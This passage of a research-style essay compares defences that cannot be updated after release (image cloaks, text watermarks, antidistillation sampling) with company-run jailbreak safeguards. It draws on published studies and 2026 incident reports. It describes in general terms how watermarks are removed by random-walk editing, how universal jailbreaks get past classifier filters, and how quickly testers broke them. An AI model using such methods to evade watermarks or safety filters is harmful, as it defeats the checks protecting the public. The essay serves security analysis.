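The short simulations seemed to improve protection slightly before the attack, but they made no difference to how long it lasted. The long simulations clearly worked against this attack, but they made the model worse for everyone who uses it, including people who have never heard of cloaks. Quality on uncloaked pictures fell by 5.2 decibels, which means the average squared error more than tripled.

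An attack of 20 epochs is also small here, because the attacker trained on only 73 Monet paintings, which makes 1,460 single-image passes in total. Training the defence took 36 hours on a single consumer graphics card, on top of 35 hours for the initial alignment. Kang and colleagues call their result "a delay on a single consumer GPU, not security", and advise people not to rely on it when publishing work they couldn't accept being edited.

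They list several reasons for caution. A second run with identical settings ended at 0.495 instead of 0.622, and one of the 100 test pictures never had any protection. The attack changed only the encoder, although the defence also used the decoder, and nobody tuned the attack to this defence. A damaged model can also score as if it were protected. When they left out the part of the training that preserves the model's normal behaviour, the score stayed above the threshold for 20 epochs, but the model could no longer reproduce ordinary pictures.

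The scheme also assumes that the adversary cannot get an unprotected version of the parts the developer changed. That is false for the model in the experiment, because the original Stable Diffusion 2.1 is public, and a forger could also use any other generator. A developer could make the assumption true for a new model by releasing it only in protected form. Even then, an improved version would not reach files that people had already downloaded, and the cloaks on pictures artists had already posted would work only with generators trained to recognise them. Better training might make the delay much longer, but it would not let the developer respond to an attack that somebody invents later.

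### Watermarks and the random walk

Companies that keep their weights private still publish their models' outputs, which they cannot recall. A watermark lets the company recognise these outputs later. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a well-known version for text. Before the model picks each word, the software uses a secret key and the preceding word to divide the vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" list, then makes green words somewhat more likely. Readers don't notice the watermark, but someone with the key can detect it by counting the green words.

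Suppose half of the vocabulary is green each time. An ordinary text of 200 words should then contain about 100 green words, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7. A watermarked text might contain 140, which is 5.7 standard deviations above the average and would happen by chance less than once in a hundred million texts. If somebody replaces half of the words at random and the others keep their colours, the text will have about 120 green words, only 2.8 standard deviations above the average. About one ordinary text in 400 would score as high, so a detector that must avoid false accusations could not flag it.

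Watermarks have an advantage over cloaks because the adversary sees the text but not the key. Knowing exactly how the method works is not enough to identify the green words. The company can also change the key or the method at any time, though only for future texts.

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) argues that a secret key is not enough. It concerns strong watermarks, which nobody can remove without noticeably lowering the quality of the output, and proves them impossible under two assumptions. The first is that the adversary can tell whether a changed answer is as good as the one he started with. The second is that he can make small random changes that often preserve quality, and that enough of them can lead from any good answer to practically any other. The proof then describes a random walk:

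1. Start with the watermarked answer.
2. Make a small random change, and keep it if the answer is still as good.
3. Repeat until the current answer no longer depends on the first one.

The attacker now has effectively a random good answer to the same question. A usable detector must rarely flag texts that the model did not write, so few of the possible good answers can carry the mark. If 1% do, the walk fails about 1% of the time. The attacker does not need the key, and his model can be weaker than the one that wrote the text, because judging and lightly editing an answer can be easier than writing it.

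The argument depends on the company having to commit to the text first, after which the adversary can edit it for as long as he likes. It covers every watermark of this kind, including ones nobody has invented yet, so it is much more general than any of the attacks on cloaks. But it doesn't establish how long the walk takes, which matters.

Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues tested both assumptions in *Sandcastles in the Storm* (2025). After hundreds of edits, every text still showed traces of the original, so the random walk was far from complete. The automatic judges of quality were right only 77% of the time, and their mistakes accumulated. The attack removed the watermark from 26% of texts, but the success rate fell to 10% when human reviewers checked that quality had been preserved.

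So the proof does not mean that removing a text watermark is easy today. But these results depend on the editing and judging models of the time, and a company cannot stop either from improving after it has released a text. Watermarks can also be removed without a random walk. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, image editors erased several image watermarks this way. A watermark can still catch people who paste a model's answer without changing it, which is most of what is needed for some purposes.

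### Text that makes a poor teacher

Competitors can copy much of a model's ability by training a smaller "student" model on its answers, a technique called distillation. The reasoning that many models write before answering is especially useful for this. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) proposes altering that reasoning slightly so that a student trained on it learns less.

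Language models choose each token at random according to a set of probabilities, and the method changes these probabilities. The company cannot know what student a copier will train, so it uses a small model of its own as a stand-in, much as a cloaking tool uses a surrogate. It makes a second version of the stand-in by moving the weights a small distance ε in the direction that raises its error on a set of test problems. For each possible next token, the software then computes

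harm = [log(probability under the worsened stand-in) − log(probability under the normal stand-in)] ÷ ε

If the worsened version gives a token a higher probability than the normal version does, that token would push a student towards being worse. The software adds λ times the token's harm score to the logarithm of its usual probability, then converts the results back into probabilities that add up to 100%. Suppose the model would choose one of two words with probabilities of 60% and 40%, their harm scores are 0 and 0.5, and λ is 1. The weights become 0.6 and 0.4 × e^0.5 ≈ 0.66, so the second word's probability rises to about 52%. A larger λ does more damage to the student but also causes the company's own model to make more mistakes, which its paying customers see.

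In the original experiments, the student came from a different family of models than the stand-in, and it still lost considerably more accuracy on mathematics problems than the teacher did. That is a reasonable test of transfer. But the design shares the weakness that made unlearnable examples fail, because the copier receives the text first and then chooses the student, the training method and any cleaning. The copier could have another model rewrite the reasoning, keep only the solutions whose final answers check out, or mix in clean examples. A pretrained student may also be harder to mislead, as pretrained classifiers were. A convincing test would have to let the copier try all of these and judge the design by the best result.

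Unlike a forger, he doesn't know which stand-in the company used or how large λ was, he has to pay for the answers, and the company can change its settings between requests. But none of this affects the answers he has already saved. The deeper problem for the company is that customers want reasoning they can follow, and such reasoning usually contains what a student needs to learn. The company can avoid this by showing only a summary or the final answer, but then customers have less to check.

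## Safeguards that can be changed after an attack

A company that runs a language model on its own servers can replace a safeguard at any time, for every user at once. It can then refuse new requests, though it cannot recall answers people have already saved. Comparing these safeguards with cloaks helps show how much of cloaks' weakness comes from the protector's inability to respond to an attack.

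### How a company responds

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a field, such as biological weapons, so an attacker can reuse it. Besides refusal training, many companies run classifiers, smaller models that read the conversation and block it if it looks dangerous.

The response to a new jailbreak usually goes through four stages.

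1. The company monitors its traffic. Classifiers check exchanges as they happen, and the company stores records for later analysis. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to catch attacks spread over many requests, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026).
2. Somebody detects the jailbreak, either in these records or by finding it independently and reporting it, often for a reward.
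3. Engineers retrain the classifier on examples of the attack and check how many harmless requests it now blocks.
4. The company suspends the attackers' accounts.

*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) recounts how Anthropic went through part of this cycle. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and researchers at Amazon found a way to make the model identify software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code that exploited a flaw. After learning of this, the US government imposed export controls on 12 June. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched the model off for everyone. It then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and restored access on 1 July.

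The 19 days offline are little evidence of how long a jailbreak would keep working in a running service. This jailbreak was also fairly minor, since Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws. The repair has a drawback, as the new classifier blocks harmless coding requests more often.

The owner can also loosen a safeguard later, so starting out too cautious does less harm. At launch, Fable 5 passed most questions about biology and chemistry to a weaker model. In August, Anthropic cut the biology blocks by about 85%, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026).

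### The four conditions, compared with a cloak

A model on a company's servers differs from a cloaked picture on each of the four conditions that put the protector at a disadvantage.

| Condition | Cloaked picture | Model on the company's servers |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the defence | Possible only for new pictures | Possible for every later request |
| The adversary's knowledge | He has the file and can run the tool | He sees answers and refusals, but not the classifier's weights |
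| Feedback | The protector gets almost none | The company has records and outside reports |
| Resources | The adversary often has more | The company usually has more |

The difference in knowledge is smaller than it looks, because Anthropic has published how its classifiers work and an attacker can learn a lot by trial and error. But his attempts leave records, and he may lose his account, whereas a forger can test a hundred removal methods on his own computer without anyone noticing. Anthropic also doubled the number of people working on its cybersecurity safeguards in the month before Fable 5's launch. Few criminals could match those resources, though a state might.

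A company with good monitoring also closely resembles the defender in the earlier proof about reactive security, because it sees most attacks and can move its resources in response. The proof also assumes that the defender can survive individual attacks. Whether the company can depends on what the jailbreak lets people do.

### Retraining on a single example

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) measured how well a filter can recover after an attack. The study used six published jailbreak strategies against three language models, each behind a filter that read the user's request. In the main test, the defender saw one successful example of each strategy. Another language model wrote up to 1,000 variants of each example, aimed at different harmful requests, and the defender retrained the filter on these variants and on ordinary requests.

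Retraining cut the success rate of the same strategies by a factor of more than 240, and that of altered versions by a factor of more than 15. Across both kinds of attack, about 12% still succeeded when the defender retrained only on the observed examples, compared with 1.3% when the generated variants were included. After retraining, the filter refused only slightly more ordinary requests. A simpler response, in which a language model writes text patterns for the filter to block, also worked well against the same strategies but lost more of its effect against altered ones than retraining did.

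These results are encouraging, but the test was easier than defending against real attackers. The researchers prepared the altered attacks in advance, so nobody had designed them to beat the retrained filter. They also assumed that the company could recognise harmful answers after sending them. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know the response method may find ways to exploit it.

### Anthropic's classifiers

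Anthropic has paid people to try to break its filters in several rounds of testing. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an early version, with one classifier for requests and another for answers. Anthropic trains both on artificial examples based on written rules about what to allow, so it can change what they block by editing the rules and retraining. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the early version refused 0.38% of real requests and added 23% to computing costs. Testers later found ways past it, partly because the answer classifier did not have access to the request.

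Cunningham and colleagues therefore built a classifier that reads the answer together with the request. To reduce the computation this required, they later added a probe, a simple calculation on numbers that the main model already produces while writing its answer. Only exchanges that the probe flags as suspicious, about 5.5% of traffic, go to the larger classifier.

The table shows how four versions did against human testers. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions about weapons. Compute use is relative to the first row.

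| Filter | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 100% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 150% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 28% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 3.5% |

In a month-long trial on real traffic, the last version flagged 0.05% of requests, clearly a smaller share than earlier versions. The gain in security is less certain. At the rate in the first row, 198,000 attempts would turn up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The result could therefore be due to chance, even though testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on this version.

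Paid testers may also miss jailbreaks that better-equipped attackers would find. The testers found no jailbreak that made the third version answer all eight questions in detail. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the reward programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort.

Getting past a filter can make the model less useful, much as removing a cloak can damage the picture. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but only 32% and 49% under two of the attacks. The gap between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find methods that weaken the model less.

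Retraining is not always enough. CyberScoop reports that US and UK government researchers found a universal jailbreak so severe that Anthropic restructured its entire safeguard system instead of trying to patch it.

### How long experts need

The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the British government's AI Security Institute, compares two leading systems released six months apart. The institute's experts needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known universal jailbreak for biological misuse on one system, but over seven hours on the other, where they had to develop a new jailbreak.

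This is roughly a 40-fold increase, but it compares only two systems, in one of the fields that companies defend best. Basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some other recent systems, and the institute has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested. It concludes that protection depends mostly on how much effort the developer puts into it. More capable models were not noticeably harder to break.

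Results from 2026 don't clearly continue the trend. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute's team got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. According to SC Media, the team jailbroke Fable 5 for single requests within a few hours. After about two days it had extended the method to some multi-step tasks, but it could not complete long attacks. The institute said these times did not measure Fable 5's relative robustness, because the testing window was short and the team had to adapt its methods to a new kind of task.

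An attacker who fails against one model can try another. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the non-profit FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks on four leading models to estimate how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. For Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to find one that worked in every field tested, and finding one for Gemini 3.1 Pro took less than $300. FAR.AI found none for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and put the likely cost at more than $14,000. These estimates assume an attacker who makes little effort, and an expert could probably find more jailbreaks. As with published weights, a good safeguard protects the public less when attackers can switch to a model that is cheaper to break.

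### Harm before and after the repair

A quick response limits the harm from a jailbreak but does not prevent it. If attackers use the jailbreak a times a day, and the company takes D days to detect it and R days to repair the safeguard, then

expected harm = a × (D + R) × average harm per use

Suppose attackers succeed five times a day, and the company takes six days to notice and two more to retrain its filter. That allows 40 harmful uses. Noticing in three days would reduce this to 25. The cloak on a picture that somebody has already copied can't be repaired, so the harm continues for as long as anyone wants to use the copy.

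The formula assumes that the repair works completely. If the new filter misses one attack in ten, attackers still succeed once every two days, which adds 40 harmful uses over the next 80 days. The company may never notice an attack that looks like ordinary work, and even one such use a day adds up to 365 in a year. A repair also can't undo a leak, because someone who has saved dangerous instructions can keep them and pass them on, just as a forger can with a copied drawing.

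Jailbreaks also differ greatly in how much harm they allow, and people disagree about what counts as one. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 soon after its launch, and that Anthropic rejected the claim. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks in cybersecurity. The score depends on how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to obtain. Assessors can raise the score if the jailbreak exploits a fundamental ability of the model that would take a long time to patch.

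An average can hide the risk of a single disaster. If each of the 40 uses has a 1% chance of causing one, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. Detecting the jailbreak three days sooner only lowers that to 22%. Peng and colleagues therefore caution against relying on rapid response alone where one harmful answer could do great damage. They expect it to work better when an attacker needs a long series of exchanges or first tries the jailbreak on something minor, because the company then has time to notice.

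### Giving defenders a head start

Moving first can also help defenders. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it was giving Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, but not to the public. The model was better than almost all human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws, and these organisations could use it to fix their software before attackers had a similar model. Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, became available to everyone nine weeks later.

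According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 22 May. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model in an earlier version.

A fix for a flaw lasts because it removes what the attack needs. Suppose one page of a bank's website doesn't require a password. Once the bank adds the check, even a much better model can't exploit that flaw. A cloak, by contrast, leaves the drawing in the file for a better model to read. A new model may still find other flaws in the website, and a careless fix can introduce one, but the original fix keeps working.

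A fix still has to reach the people who use the software. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. More patches were likely to follow, since maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public. But patching a serious flaw took two weeks on average, and some maintainers were so overloaded that they asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic later planned to shift its support from finding flaws to getting fixes written and installed.

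A published patch can also help attackers, because they can study it to find the flaw it fixes and then attack machines that don't have it yet. Those machines are much like pictures with an outdated cloak, except that their owners can still update them.

The AI Security Institute uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when defenders learn of a dangerous capability and when malicious people can use it. Strong safeguards on the most capable models can lengthen this period, but it is temporary. Building a model with the same capability gets cheaper over time, and eventually somebody may release one without adequate safeguards.

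### Do adversarial examples predict safety failures?

Peng and colleagues worried that language models would repeat the history of image classifiers, whose new defences often failed despite a decade of research. Later results fit this pattern, since adaptive attacks beat most of twelve language-model defences and the AI Security Institute has a record of breaking every system. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so it aims to make them take so much time and effort that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale.

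A single successful attack need not mean that the defence has failed. In research on classifiers, the adversary often had full access to the model, and each misclassified image counted as a success. Someone attacking a company's model has to use an account that the company can monitor and close, and their first success may give them nothing they couldn't find elsewhere. The record of adversarial examples is therefore a better guide to whether someone will get past a filter than to how much harm will follow.

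FAR.AI is more optimistic about the filters themselves, and writes that "Security today is a choice, not a limit of technology." It says every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack for which defences already exist. But FAR.AI built its attacks by recombining known techniques, so the test was unlikely to reveal a new class. Its results show that Grok and Gemini could have had much better protection, but not that the two stronger models would withstand a new class of attack.

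Companies can also combine safeguards. Anthropic uses classifiers, refusal training, limits on who gets access, and later analysis of stored traffic. If three layers each miss 10% of attacks independently, only 0.1% get past all three, but if they all miss the same attacks, 10% do. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and a classifier made more independent errors than two classifiers did, and that pairing them stopped more attacks than a pair of classifiers that used more compute. An adaptive attacker will look for attacks that all the layers miss, but will have fewer to choose from. Artists have not gained in the same way from combining Nightshade with Glaze, and the combination made the perturbation easier to detect.

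The history of adversarial examples is most worrying for jailbreaks that could help someone cause mass deaths. With these jailbreaks, as in the classifier tests, the first success may be the one that matters, so a company that retrains its filter the next day may be too late.
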